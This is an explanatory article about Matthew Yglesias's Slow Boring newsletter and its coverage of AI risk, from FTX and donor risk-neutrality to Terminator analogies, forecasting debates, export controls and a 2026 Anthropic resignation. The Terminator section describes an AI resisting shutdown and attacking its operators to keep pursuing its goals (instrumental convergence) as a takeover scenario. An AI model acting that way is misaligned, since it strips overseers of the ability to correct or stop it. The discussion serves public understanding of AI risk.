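# Slow Boring: Matthew Yglesias's newsletter on AI risk and AI policy

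## What is Slow Boring, and how did AI risk come into it?

Slow Boring is a newsletter about politics and public policy, mostly American, that the journalist Matthew Yglesias started in November 2020 on Substack, a platform where writers sell subscriptions directly to readers. Yglesias began blogging as a Harvard undergraduate, wrote for The American Prospect, The Atlantic and Slate, and in 2014 co-founded the news site Vox, which he left to start the newsletter. Its name comes from a 1919 lecture, "Politics as a Vocation", in which the German sociologist Max Weber compared politics to boring slowly through hard boards. The newsletter covers AI along with housing, elections, the economy and disputes within the Democratic Party. AI has not been its main subject, but Yglesias took an interest in the technology's dangers more than a year before ChatGPT made it famous.

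### Format, politics and readers

Paying subscribers get at least four columns a week and, on Fridays, a mailbag in which Yglesias answers readers' questions. Free subscribers get one or two articles a week. There are also discussion threads and, since April 2026, a weekly podcast, The Argument, which Yglesias hosts with the journalist Jerusalem Demsas. He wrote in Slow Boring's *My new podcast* that one host defends a position each week and the two then debate it. Yglesias has a small staff, but he writes his posts himself and seldom uses the staff's help with research, according to a November 2025 account by his colleague Halina Bennet. A tenth of the proceeds goes to a fund at GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of how much good a donation does.

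Yglesias writes from the centre-left. WelcomeStack's *Yglesias 101*, a 2023 post by a group that supports moderate Democrats, presents him as the leading proponent of "popularism", the idea that politicians should prioritise policies and language that most voters like. He also holds that party elites chose polarisation and could choose otherwise. Critics to his left think he flatters the powerful. A writer in The Nation (2026) called him a "working-class soothsayer to the elite" who tells corporate Democrats what they want to hear about the voters they have lost.

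Slow Boring has a small readership by the standards of national media, but thousands of its readers pay. Soon after the November 2022 midterm elections, Dan Zak of the Washington Post put the number of paying subscribers at 13,000 or more, in a profile that James Joyner quoted at length in Outside the Beltway's *Matt Yglesias' Return to His Roots*. By WelcomeStack's count, the number was 15,000 by October 2023, out of more than 100,000 subscribers in total. Yglesias gave the latest exact figure, 18,000, to Business Insider in October 2024, as Maher noted in *More than 50 newsletters earn $500,000+ on Substack* (2025). A November 2026 directory entry, Reletter's *Slow Boring*, gives only "tens of thousands of paid subscribers". This is a band on Substack's leaderboards that starts at 10,000, if Maher's account is right, so the entry doesn't show whether the number has grown since 2024.

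Some of those readers have worked in government. Zak's profile, as excerpted at Outside the Beltway, cites a digital strategist's finding that the newsletter tied for first among those that members of Joe Biden's transition team followed. At least one post, on the negotiations over Biden's Build Back Better bill, reportedly circulated among White House staff. Ron Klain, then Biden's chief of staff, praised Yglesias to Zak for "unconventional wisdom", and Janet Yellen, the treasury secretary, called him in September 2022. But an anonymous White House official told Zak that Yglesias was "not super influential". All of this evidence comes from the Biden years and concerns economic policy and party strategy more than technology.

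### The vocabulary of AI risk

People who worry about advanced AI use some terms that readers of political columns may not know. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. One route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system does the research that makes the next one more capable. The alignment problem is how to build a very capable AI system whose goals and conduct stay acceptable to people, and faster self-improvement leaves less time to solve it.

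Much of the early funding for research on these questions came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Export controls have so far been a blunter tool for governments. These US rules restrict the sale of advanced AI chips, and the equipment used to make them, to countries such as China.

Yglesias has added two words of his own. One is "safetyist", meaning someone who thinks advanced AI carries a real chance of catastrophe. *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (Yglesias, 2026), a mailbag column, splits the position into two claims: that AI capabilities will accelerate in a transformative way, and that this has a nontrivial chance of leading to human extinction. The label covers people who put that chance at 5% and people who put it at 85%. The economist Tyler Cowen had challenged people worried about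 AI to name investments that would pay off if they were right. Yglesias replied that the tips he had received from safetyists were mostly optimistic ones, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. The first claim matters most to an investor, and safetyists and the greatest enthusiasts for AI agree on it.

His other term, "normalizer", covers anyone who treats AI as just another technology product, whether or not they like AI. Normalizers therefore disagree with safetyists on the first claim, before the question of extinction comes up.

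### From a podcast to a recurring subject

In a September 2026 column, *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.* (Yglesias, 2026), Yglesias described how he became interested in AI risk, though most of the column is about what the AI industry and the government should do. In March 2021 he hosted the journalist Kelsey Piper on "The Weeds", Vox's policy podcast, where she made the case for caring about AI safety. Soon afterwards he talked with Holden Karnofsky about Karnofsky's turn towards the same subject. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell and then helped build Open Philanthropy, a large funder of EA causes. Yglesias had known him for years and had "always taken [him] very seriously".

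Yglesias came to AI through people whose judgement he already trusted on other questions, especially how to give money away, rather than through computer science or Silicon Valley. He had donated to GiveWell's top charities for years before he attended an effective altruism conference. Relying on trusted people is a reasonable way for a generalist to decide what deserves a hearing, but it also meant that damage to the movement's reputation could weaken his reasons for listening.

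Yglesias wrote that he has "dabbled" in the subject since 2021, including in an essay on the Terminator films, and has spoken regularly with people who work on AI safety. He has also resisted the urge to write only about AI. When Jacob Coxon, a senior employee of the AI company Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over the danger of human extinction, Yglesias at first thought little of it, because he had known for years that the leading companies employed many people with such fears. Coxon's resignation then became a national story, and Yglesias conceded that over-familiarity with the topic had "a little bit poisoned" his news judgement.

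By 2025, Yglesias was using AI regularly as well as writing about it. When asked for the most underrated story in the world in the mailbag *Cyborg Slow Boring* (2025), he named the power of the leading AI models and how fast they were improving. He uses them mainly to review the academic literature on a question before he writes. He judged the results better than a human researcher's in some ways and worse in some important ones, but so fast and cheap that he could request many more of them.

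Other writers with similar readers also took up the subject. One was Ezra Klein, who co-founded Vox with Yglesias and is now at the New York Times. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ezra Klein on existential risk from AI*, he argued that governments could slow AI down by requiring companies to meet a standard before they release a product.

### The collapse of FTX

In November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and could not return its customers' money. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known donor in effective altruism, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. In Slow Boring's *Some thoughts on the FTX collapse*, Yglesias explained what he had seen in Bankman-Fried and what he still believed.

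The two had met some months earlier near Yglesias's house, where they split the bill for mocktails and vegan snacks. Bankman-Fried proposed a new publication with writers he liked, including Yglesias, who declined. Yglesias told him that he earned plenty from the newsletter and that, since they agreed on many important issues, he could help those causes more if he kept his credibility by not taking the money.

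Yglesias had taken no money, but he had defended Bankman-Fried in print, and he wrote that "a reckoning is due" for those who had done so. Before they met, he had argued that effective altruism was not a front for crypto lobbying, since Bankman-Fried's commitment to utilitarian ethics was lifelong. He had also warned that a man who sought wealth in order to save humanity might lobby more ruthlessly than one who merely wanted to be rich. He had not seriously considered the possibility of theft. Bankman-Fried's lack of enthusiasm for crypto had even reassured him, because it suggested a man selling shovels in a gold rush who did not much care whether there was gold. Yglesias gave Zak a plainer explanation, reproduced by Outside the Beltway, that he had assumed a company with a $20 billion valuation must have something to it.

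Yglesias kept several claims from effective altruism. People in rich countries could do tremendous good by giving somewhat more. Most philanthropy is not even meant to maximise its benefit to humanity. Cash for the world's poorest people does good on a large scale, and several health and nutrition programmes do better still. Cheap regulation and promising research could relieve a lot of animal suffering. Biotechnology is raising the risk of engineered pandemics. American political donors neglect issues such as housing supply and international labour mobility.

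AI was also on the list, and was the only item he introduced with "more speculatively". He wrote that the technology was progressing very rapidly, and that most of the research was done either by companies mainly interested in selling advertisements or by Chinese firms that wanted to entrench a tyrannical regime. He said neither group paid much attention to the risks. He wanted workable regulation and more responsible research programmes.

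That passage is a complaint about who controls a powerful technology. It doesn't estimate the danger, mention extinction or appeal to future generations, and a reader could accept it without any view on superintelligence. It also fits Google and Meta better than OpenAI or Anthropic. Four years later Yglesias described the industry differently. He traced its modern origins largely to worries about safety, and said the leading companies were full of employees who believe their work might kill everyone.

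Yglesias had reservations about two parts of effective altruism, longtermism and the EA community as a set of social institutions. Longtermism is the view that the effects of present actions on the very distant future should be a leading moral priority. Longtermists care about existential risk especially because extinction would rule out all future lives. Yglesias found the idea "a little bit confused" and noted that his own list was closer to the priorities of Open Philanthropy, the vehicle for Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna's giving, than to those of Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. A good part of Bankman-Fried's giving had gone to "community building" in EA, and Yglesias thought it was hard to know what such grants accomplished. After his first EA conference, he had felt surer that he would keep donating to GiveWell than that he would ever attend another conference,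 and the scandal strengthened that feeling.

### Should a donor be neutral about risk?

In the most careful part of the essay, Yglesias argues that Bankman-Fried would have been making a mistake even if he had been honest. Bankman-Fried believed that someone as rich as he was should be indifferent between keeping his fortune and staking all of it on a fair coin toss that would double it or wipe it out. This is called risk neutrality. A risk-neutral donor considers only expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's worth multiplied by its probability, and ignores how far apart the outcomes are.

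80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation within effective altruism, had argued for this attitude when it introduced its own interview with Bankman-Fried. Someone choosing between a certain $1 million to keep and a 10% chance of $15 million would be sensible to play safe, because the first million changes a life far more than the fifteenth. But a donor choosing between a certain $1 billion to give away and a 10% chance of $15 billion should gamble, because the gamble is worth $1.5 billion on average and all of the money would do good.

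Yglesias accepted the reasoning for small donors to global health. Suppose a hundred of them each choose between a certain $1 million and a 10% chance of $15 million. They raise $100 million if they all take the certain money, and about $150 million if they all gamble, since about ten of them will win. Being part of a group also reduces the risk from bad luck. If the gambles are independent, there is only about a 12% chance that six or fewer donors win and the group raises less than $100 million. The needs of the world's poor are so large that the extra $50 million does about as much good per dollar as the first $100 million.

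The argument breaks down for one donor with billions who pays for grant-making, community building and political advocacy. This donor has no ninety-nine colleagues, and nine times out of ten the 10% gamble leaves nothing at all. Yglesias's first objection was that returns diminish in such fields, since the best projects get their money first. Write V(w) for the good that a fortune w can do, and count a fortune of zero as doing no good. A double-or-nothing bet with a probability p of winning is then worth taking only if

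p × V(2w) > V(w).

If twice the money does twice the good, the bet is worth taking if p is above one half, and at exactly one half the donor is indifferent, as Bankman-Fried said. But if twice the money does only 40% more good, p must exceed 1/1.4, or about 71%.

His second objection was that instability itself does harm. People do not want to join projects that may vanish without warning, and a sudden closure strands a project's staff and resources. Losing the bet therefore leaves the cause worse off than if the donor had never appeared. Yglesias imagined a "Probability Fairy" who offers Bankman-Fried odds of 50.00001% on all his money. Taking the bet would raise the expected sum of money very slightly, but a loss would still do much more harm than a win would do good. A donor who followed the rule consistently would also have to keep accepting such offers, and after ten of them the chance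 of having any money left would be about one in a thousand.

One reader, commenting under the Slow Boring essay, thought that only the second objection worked. The reader argued that the world probably has more than $15 billion of need, so diminishing returns are beside the point, and that the problem is that people come to rely on money once a donor has promised it. The point about need holds for cash transfers to the poor, as Yglesias had already granted, but it is much less convincing for lobbying or a young research field, where capable people and sound projects can run out long before the money does. Still, the reader was right that reliance is enough on its own. Even if every dollar does equal good, a fair coin toss is a bad bet when losing also harms people who were relying on the money.

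The same reader objected to drawing any lessons about effective altruism from FTX. He or she argued that nobody judges New York's Lincoln Center by the politics of the Koch brothers, whose name is on one of its buildings, and that one man had simply behaved badly, with no evidence that the fraud came from applying utilitarian ethics. This is persuasive as a defence of the ideas, and Yglesias did not drop any of the claims on his list, including the one about AI. He also said he did not know what part an excessive appetite for risk had played in the collapse. But his charge against the movement's leaders was narrower, and the Lincoln Center comparison does not answer it. While FTX was still thriving, 80,000 Hours had called Bankman-Fried's approach to giving "totally rational", a judgement about an idea that was open to criticism whether or not he was a thief.

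## Why does Slow Boring say the danger from AI deserves attention?

Yglesias first wrote about the danger at length in *The case for Terminator analogies*, published in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Many of the smartest people he had met thought the alignment problem was the most serious issue facing humanity, and they disliked comparisons to *The Terminator*. Yglesias thought the comparison was good as long as people focused on the right part of the story.

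### Why Skynet attacks

In The Terminator, a military AI system called Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity. Most viewers remember the android, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, that Skynet later sends back in time to kill the resistance leader's mother. Yglesias calls the androids a distraction. If people think AI risk means a strong robot in a leather jacket with a shotgun, they will understandably find it idiotic. The nuclear war happens off screen and requires no robot body, since a computer can launch a missile.

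The two films explain the attack differently. In *The Terminator*, a resistance fighter says that the defence computers "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". Yglesias takes this to mean that someone told Skynet to eliminate threats and it applied the instruction to everyone. This illustrates how hard it is to specify a goal. An order that seems clear to a general depends on assumptions the general never states, and a more capable machine will carry out a badly specified order more thoroughly.

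Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics have the same weakness, according to a critique that Yglesias quotes. One law forbids a robot from letting a human come to harm through inaction. A robot that followed it strictly would interfere constantly to prevent even the smallest risks. Following it loosely would depend on human intuitions about when the law applies, which nobody has turned into code.

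In *Terminator 2*, Skynet starts to learn "at a geometric rate" and its operators panic and try to switch it off. It fires its missiles at Russia because it knows the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. In this film the humans really are a threat to Skynet, because it cannot achieve its goals if it is switched off. AI safety researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that machines with very different goals would share certain intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and removing whatever might stop them. A better-worded order might have prevented the war in *The Terminator*, but it would not help much in *Terminator 2*, because a machine can carry out almost any order better if it stays on. Yglesias concludes that people have to worry about the design of a dangerous system before they create it, since trying to disable it afterwards could end in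 catastrophe.

Yglesias had tried the analogy on Kelsey Piper a year earlier, when he played a clip from *Terminator 2* on "The Weeds" and asked whether the threat was real. Piper answered that AI risk did not look much like the film, and that stories about robots who deeply loathe humanity had damaged work on the subject. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, transcribed the exchange and argued that the honest answer was yes. The case for concern rests on two premises, that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. The film contains both, and its AI, Skynet, does not hate anyone. skluug suspected that critics were thinking of *The Matrix*, in which the AI villain describes humanity as a plague.

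skluug treats both Terminator films as stories of instrumental convergence, whereas Yglesias finds a separate explanation in each. The line in the first film is short enough to support either reading. skluug also granted that the films leave things out. People and machines fight on roughly equal terms, which a superintelligence would not allow, so the real problem might be "worse than Terminator". And a single system seizes power quickly, while other researchers expect society to come to depend on many AI systems that then fail. A reader who commented under the Slow Boring essay described another danger that is missing from the films, by analogy with what people do to animals. Humans drive other species to extinction without hating or fearing them, simply because they are in the way.

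### Narrow AI, general AI and public attention

AI researchers who thought the fear was irrational also disliked the films. Yglesias cites a BBC article in which Edward Grefenstette, then at Facebook's AI laboratory, said uncontrollable, all-powerful AI was "not going to happen". The article mainly argued that computers built for one task, such as playing Go or recognising faces, are very different from artificial general intelligence, which could apply its abilities to almost anything. It added that such systems were a long way from controlling a body.

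Yglesias accepted the distinction between narrow and general AI and dismissed the point about bodies. For him, the important question was whether a system could start to improve as fast as Skynet does. He observed that computers had progressed very rapidly before and that AI seemed to be doing so now. In the preceding weeks, a French system had beaten eight world champions at bridge, OpenAI had released the image generator DALL-E 2, and Google had released PaLM, a language model that impressed him although he could not think of a practical use for it. He also asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to write an essay on the films and judged that it was not yet as good as the best human columnists.

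Those examples are now out of date. By late 2026 general-purpose models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. This makes the objection that AI is only good at one thing at a time much weaker. But Yglesias's two observations were about capability, and they gave no reason to think that a general system would turn on its makers. The essay relies on the logic of the films for that, which shows that the danger is coherent but not how likely it is.

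Yglesias was also unsure how much the essay's practical advice mattered. A student who hoped to work in AI safety had complained to him that few of his peers had heard of the field. Yglesias suggested using the Terminator analogy to introduce the subject, partly because it separates the concern from algorithmic bias and job losses, but he wrote that the importance of reaching the mass public was "not obvious to me". skluug had the same doubt but quoted the philosopher Toby Ord on an encouraging precedent. The films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out around the time that asteroid defence won lasting support from both American parties, though a comet had also recently been seen hitting Jupiter, so the films were not the only influence. When AI risk became national news in 2026, Yglesias pointed to real events, among them a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models,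 and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

### Are the optimists really optimists?

By August 2024 the public argument had become one between "doomers" and "optimists", and Yglesias thought both labels were wrong. *What the AI debate is really about* (2024) argues that few people who raise safety concerns say humanity is doomed. Nobody calls supporters of utility regulation "electricity doomers" for believing that an unregulated electricity industry would cause unacceptable pollution and death. They think a powerful technology is worth having and needs rules.

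His more original claim was that the vast majority of "anti-doomers" were "superintelligence skeptics" who did not expect AI to become all that powerful. The exceptions were a handful of people who would welcome humanity's replacement by machines. Some of the skeptics predicted that the AI bubble would burst, while others were cheerful about AI as they had been about earlier Silicon Valley products. These are his normalizers, and they disagree among themselves about bias, monopoly and whether the press is too kind to founders, just as people do about crypto or social media.

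*Skepticism isn’t the same as doomerism* (2024), from the publisher O'Reilly's newsletter, summarised the paid part of the essay. By its account, Yglesias held that the debate depends on how sceptical one is that someone will build a superintelligent AI in the near future. He did not claim to know whether anyone will, and wrote that a trend that has risen for four years may stop rising. Without superintelligence, he wrote, there would still be fortunes to make and ordinary regulatory problems to solve.

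Eight months later, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor openly took the position that Yglesias had attributed to the optimists. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades, because firms have to turn new methods into products and then change how they work. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

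This fits the classification well, but it also shows that Yglesias described the sceptics too narrowly. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed far more than crypto or the metaverse has. Unlike sceptics who merely think progress is about to stall, they expect systems much more advanced than today's. They doubt that those capabilities will change the world quickly or that people will lose control along the way. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they were puzzled that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had won them supporters, because they think a single product should not change anyone's view of AI's long-run path.

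Their opponents at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, agree about where the dispute lies. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group's reply, said the biggest disagreement was over recursive self-improvement, which the group expected to begin within two to ten years and to make the normal-technology calculations irrelevant. People who doubt superintelligence can still be critical of the industry. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) wrote that nobody knows how to build such machines or whether they are possible, but he was still appalled by Anthropic employees who said that their work might kill billions. Newport fits Yglesias's category because it is defined by what people expect from AI, not by whether they like it.

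In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) explained that he wants faster AI because he expects it to cure diseases, perhaps ageing too, and make billions of people much richer. He told a reader that the usefulness of general-purpose AI agents "is precisely what makes them risky", so he is not a normalizer. He also does not want humanity to be replaced, which he says would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people now alive. He thinks that extinction is very unlikely and that delay would barely reduce the risk, because technologies usually become safe through use.

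Barnett and safetyists both expect AI to be enormously powerful, but they disagree about probabilities. He estimates that a ten-year delay would result in nearly a billion deaths that faster medical progress might have prevented, or roughly 100 million for each year. Cutting the risk of extinction by ten percentage points would save an expected 800 million of today's eight billion lives, so he would gladly accept a one-year delay for that reduction. A one-point cut would save an expected 80 million, and he would not wait ten years for that. On this arithmetic, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 1.25 points. The calculation ignores future generations, which should suit Yglesias, who has never been comfortable with longtermism.

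One counterexample does not refute a claim about most optimists, and Yglesias had no survey to support or undermine it. But people like Barnett matter out of proportion to their number. They hope AI will become very powerful, so evidence that this is happening will not persuade them of the safetyist view.

### When everything depends on one forecast

In February 2026 Yglesias applied the same division to his own work. He wrote in Slow Boring's *A.I. progress is giving me writer's block* that he had planned a column about teachers. Schools once employed many of America's most able women because other professions were largely closed to them, and lost them when those professions opened up. If AI reduced the demand for lawyers and accountants, some of that talent might return to teaching.

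Two objections undermined the idea. When Yglesias pitched it to Kate, she asked whether the same process might make a traditional education less valuable. He then put it to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which replied that better pay relative to other professions would take years to improve the teaching workforce, and AI would keep advancing in the meantime. Yglesias decided that the problem went well beyond schools, writing that questions about almost any medium-term policy "collapse into arguments about the future trajectory of A.I."

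*Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession*, by the economist Brad DeLong, summarises and quotes the paid part of the essay. According to DeLong, Yglesias finds it plausible both that AI will level off as "just another big-deal invention" and that it will explode into superintelligence, and he does not know which to expect. The AI companies hope to use each model to build the next, so the step from GPT-5 to a model of 2031 could be much larger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-5. If that is right, arguments about the usefulness of today's chatbots hardly matter. Yglesias joked that AI might be a golden opportunity to recruit better police officers, or might mean the loss of human control over the planet, and that this was "not a very good article".

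DeLong thought Yglesias had "half-drunk" the industry's Kool-Aid, and compared him to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it cannot choose between two equal piles of hay. DeLong believes the real superintelligence already exists in the knowledge people have accumulated and shared since they invented writing, and that AI gives them better tools for searching and recombining it. He estimates that technology has improved by about 2% a year since 1875, doubling every 35 years. In each generation, roughly a fifth of the economy becomes at least five times as efficient, and the rest improves by a quarter. The learned professions are now going through this kind of change, which is uncomfortable for columnists and economists, but other people have been through it before.

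The history is less reassuring than DeLong makes it sound. He estimates that technology grew by about 10% a century in the late Middle Ages, 25% in the age of overseas empires and 100% in the Industrial Revolution, and later by 2% a year. Someone looking only at earlier centuries would not have predicted any of these accelerations. His figures show that people have adapted to large changes, but not whether growth will speed up again if machines take over the research.

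His practical advice is more convincing. He wrote that giving up on the problems of the next decade because AI might overturn everything is "certainly not helpful". If superintelligence arrives and takes control, a column about teacher recruitment will have done no harm, and if AI levels off, the column may be useful. So a writer can often assume an ordinary future without believing in it. The advice fails when a policy takes a long time to show results and AI keeps improving without becoming superintelligent, which was the problem with the column about teachers.

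Evidence from 2026 left both possibilities open. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It also says that AI cannot yet design its own successor without people, and that recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable". In May the journalist Derek Thompson observed that the normal-technology view fitted much of the evidence, since economic growth was average and American unemployment was below 5%, but he also asked what would follow if that view was wrong. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) doubted that debates about AI safety should focus on self-improvement.

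### Tyler Cowen's challenge

Tyler Cowen asked why safetyists don't bet on catastrophe if they believe it is a serious possibility. In August 2026, he suggested in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) that they spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that are far "out of the money". A put is a right to sell at a fixed price, and one fixed far below today's price is cheap because it pays only in a crash. Cowen was replying to the journalist Tom Chivers, who expected AI to enrich the economy enormously but saw some risk that it would kill everyone. Betting against the market would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Cowen answered that many of the bad scenarios include a period of great alarm during which investors would still be alive and could collect their winnings.

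In his September mailbag, Yglesias wrote that safetyists mostly give bullish investment advice, an answer he predicted would not satisfy Cowen. The safetyists he knew had suggested buying Nvidia shares or taking a job at Anthropic for the stock. Some recommended out-of-the-money call options on index funds, which pay only if the market rises steeply. Yglesias wrote that, for an investor, the opposite of the safetyist view is "it's all a bubble".

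Cowen had already said that he would not count such bets. People who buy shares for a mistaken reason still tend to earn a normal return, so the purchase does not test their beliefs. This objection is fair for Nvidia shares but not for the call options, which expire worthless if the market fails to surge. A safetyist who buys the options is risking money on the belief that AI will transform the economy.

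But Cowen largely shares that belief. When asked what could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI, he answered "Not much". He wanted evidence that people believe in the danger, and bets on AI's power don't provide that evidence, because an optimist like Barnett would make the same bets. Yglesias nearly admitted this when he called it "a little embarrassing" that the safetyist view is not more clearly distinct from optimism.

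Chivers's reply is better, and a little arithmetic shows how far it goes. Let q be the yearly chance of an AI disaster that crashes the market but leaves the investor alive and the exchanges open, and let M be the number of times its price that the put would then pay. Ignoring the extra value of money in a crisis, the put is worth buying if

q × M > 1.

If the put pays fifty times its price, q must exceed 2% for buying it to be worthwhile. The chance of extinction does not appear in the formula. Someone who thinks extinction is 20% likely could still reasonably refuse to buy the put if they expect a disaster as sudden as Skynet's. But a safetyist who expects years of worsening accidents first has a reason to buy, and Yglesias's answer does not address that case.

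Buying AI shares can also be a way of preparing for harm, so a bullish portfolio is weak evidence of whether its owner is hopeful or afraid. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a finance paper, argues that investors pay extra for AI shares partly as insurance against being displaced by AI, since the shares should do well if the investors' own work loses its value. The paper adds that the risk of extinction reduces this premium, and that practical obstacles severely limit financial protection against an AI disaster.

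Betting on AI can also lead to large losses. The hedge fund Situational Awareness lost 65% after fees in the third quarter of 2026 on AI investments made with borrowed money, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). The loss reflects the borrowing more than it reflects AI, and Cowen did not find the fund's troubles in July especially worrying.

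Cowen suspected that worriers avoid the puts because "deep down" they know that AI "really won't be that bad". Four days after the mailbag, Yglesias asked sceptics to focus on their doubts about the risk itself rather than on how strange the worriers are. He wrote that it is normal to sense that a superior non-human intelligence could be very dangerous, even if only eccentrics would have built a career on that worry ten years ago. He understood why people look at behaviour, since most of them assume that anyone who really thought AI development was dangerous would stop doing it, as Coxon had just done.

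## What does Slow Boring want AI companies and governments to do?

When Yglesias first wrote at length about AI risk, in 2022, he rejected the most obvious remedy, a law banning AI research in the United States. He argued in Slow Boring's essay on the Terminator films that such a law "just means passing the baton to China". By September 2026 he was writing about how to prevent a reckless race between companies, but the same difficulty remained, because whoever stops first may hand the lead to someone less careful.

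### Passing the baton to China

In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor tries to save the world by destroying the research programme that will produce Skynet, but the third film reveals that she only delayed it. Yglesias thought this was realistic because the American military is large, well funded and competing with Russia and China, and none of them will give up a weapon while the others keep working on it. The same competition makes the safeguards in other fiction unworkable. Asimov's robots cannot harm people, but armies will want robots that can. William Gibson imagined a "Turing Police" that enforces a rule against general AI, but Yglesias wrote that America would be disarming unilaterally if it adopted such a rule.

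That left technical research, in which someone would have to work out how to build a safe superintelligence. In a sample of small talk that Yglesias wrote for people in the field, the AI safety researcher adds that these safe systems should be able to "preempt dangerous misaligned ones". This is demanding because the careful builders have to finish first, which is a reason to race as well as to do safety research.

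Most safety rules, though, are much milder than a ban. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has argued that such rules would do little to weaken the United States' position in a race with China. The defence of his argument in a comment thread at Strange Loop Canon starts from China's shortage of chips. According to this defence, China is so far behind that it can only follow fast or panic, and it doesn't look panicked. On this account, it plans to copy the leading models quickly and win on applications, much as it already leads in manufacturing hardware.

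The thread also discusses an informal simulation, run with a language model, that came out 1.5% against regulation. The objection there is that the figure is hard to interpret, because it may give the same weight to rules slowing America by 1% or 2% as to a lack of rules letting AI kill everyone.

A 2% slowdown delays American AI development by about a week a year. If China mostly copies American models, it also loses some of that week because it has less to copy. Yglesias could accept all of this and still oppose a ban, because China might overtake the US in five years even if it can't in a week.

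But confident forecasts about China have a poor record. In *The mistake of the century*, Yglesias (2025) recalled a college course that the columnist Thomas Friedman helped teach. Friedman thought that the Chinese Communist Party would either fail to make people richer and lose its grip, or succeed and draw China into the culture of liberal democracy. Critics of globalisation expected Western companies to use China as a low-wage workshop and so undermine the safety net at home. Writing a week after the Chinese AI company DeepSeek made headlines around the world, Yglesias argued that neither camp had adequately considered what actually happened, and that Americans had badly underestimated how much China could grow under the party. This history supports his fear that China could carry AI development forward, and it is a reason to doubt anyone who is sure that Chinese companies can only follow.

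Export controls are America's main attempt to keep China behind. In December 2025 President Trump announced that his administration would approve licences to export Nvidia's H200 and other advanced chips to China. Jake Sullivan, formerly Joe Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*, objections like Sullivan's depend on how soon superintelligence will arrive. If it is a few years away, delaying China's work could decide who builds it first, and lost chip sales hardly matter. If it is distant, strict controls may not hold China back for long enough to matter, and they shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market.

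Brookings favoured the second view on the grounds that AI progress had levelled off. By 2026 that premise no longer held. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, but that he now expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. Part of his evidence came from METR, an independent evaluation organisation that spent three months inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The conditional argument still holds, but it now favours tighter controls. This is a good example of the problem that gave Yglesias writer's block in February. Controls also do nothing to make American companies more careful with the lead that the controls protect.

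### Fire codes and power plants

When Yglesias discusses AI's domestic dangers, he compares AI to things that governments already regulate. In 2024 his example was electricity generation. In May 2025, *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* used house fires, which are no longer a major national problem because people, mostly through government, set up fire departments and wrote building codes. Yglesias wrote that "lots of problems in life are solvable," but only if somebody does the work of solving them.

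Yglesias criticised Vice President JD Vance for praising AI's benefits in general terms, without engaging with specific questions about harm, in an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. Yglesias associates this habit with the technology industry and thinks it suits engineers better than politicians. An engineer who hears that self-driving cars will worsen traffic can reply that congestion pricing is an easy solution, but a politician has to get it enacted, and even a limited scheme in New York took an enormous fight. Yglesias did give Vance credit for engaging with the subject, which Trump and most Democrats had not done. He read the interview as a message to technologists who feared that worried voters would lead politicians to regulate them.

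Yglesias thinks the AI industry should be able to build data centres and should pay for its pollution. He rejected what he called de facto bans on data centres in pursuit of "arbitrary climate targets". He also rejected the Trump administration's energy policy, which in his view treats air pollution as if it did not exist. He proposed taxing pollution and taxing useful activity more lightly. In his September 2026 mailbag, he called it "politically bizarre" that the administration had chosen to be the AI industry's greatest friend without reassuring voters about electricity prices.

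These are sensible policies for ordinary dangers, but the comparison with fire is limited because cities learned what to put in their building codes from buildings that had burned down. Yglesias himself takes *Terminator 2* to mean that people may not get a second attempt with a superintelligence, so a rule against losing control of one has to work the first time. In 2025 he clearly said that AI might turn out to be a normal economic transformation, and his proposals were mostly for that case. His column sixteen months later was about the case in which AI is not a normal economic transformation.

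### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 7 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage in training a language model, and had also worked at OpenAI. He believed that creating a model capable of recursive self-improvement carried a real chance of human extinction. His post drew 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Casey Newton, 2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan.

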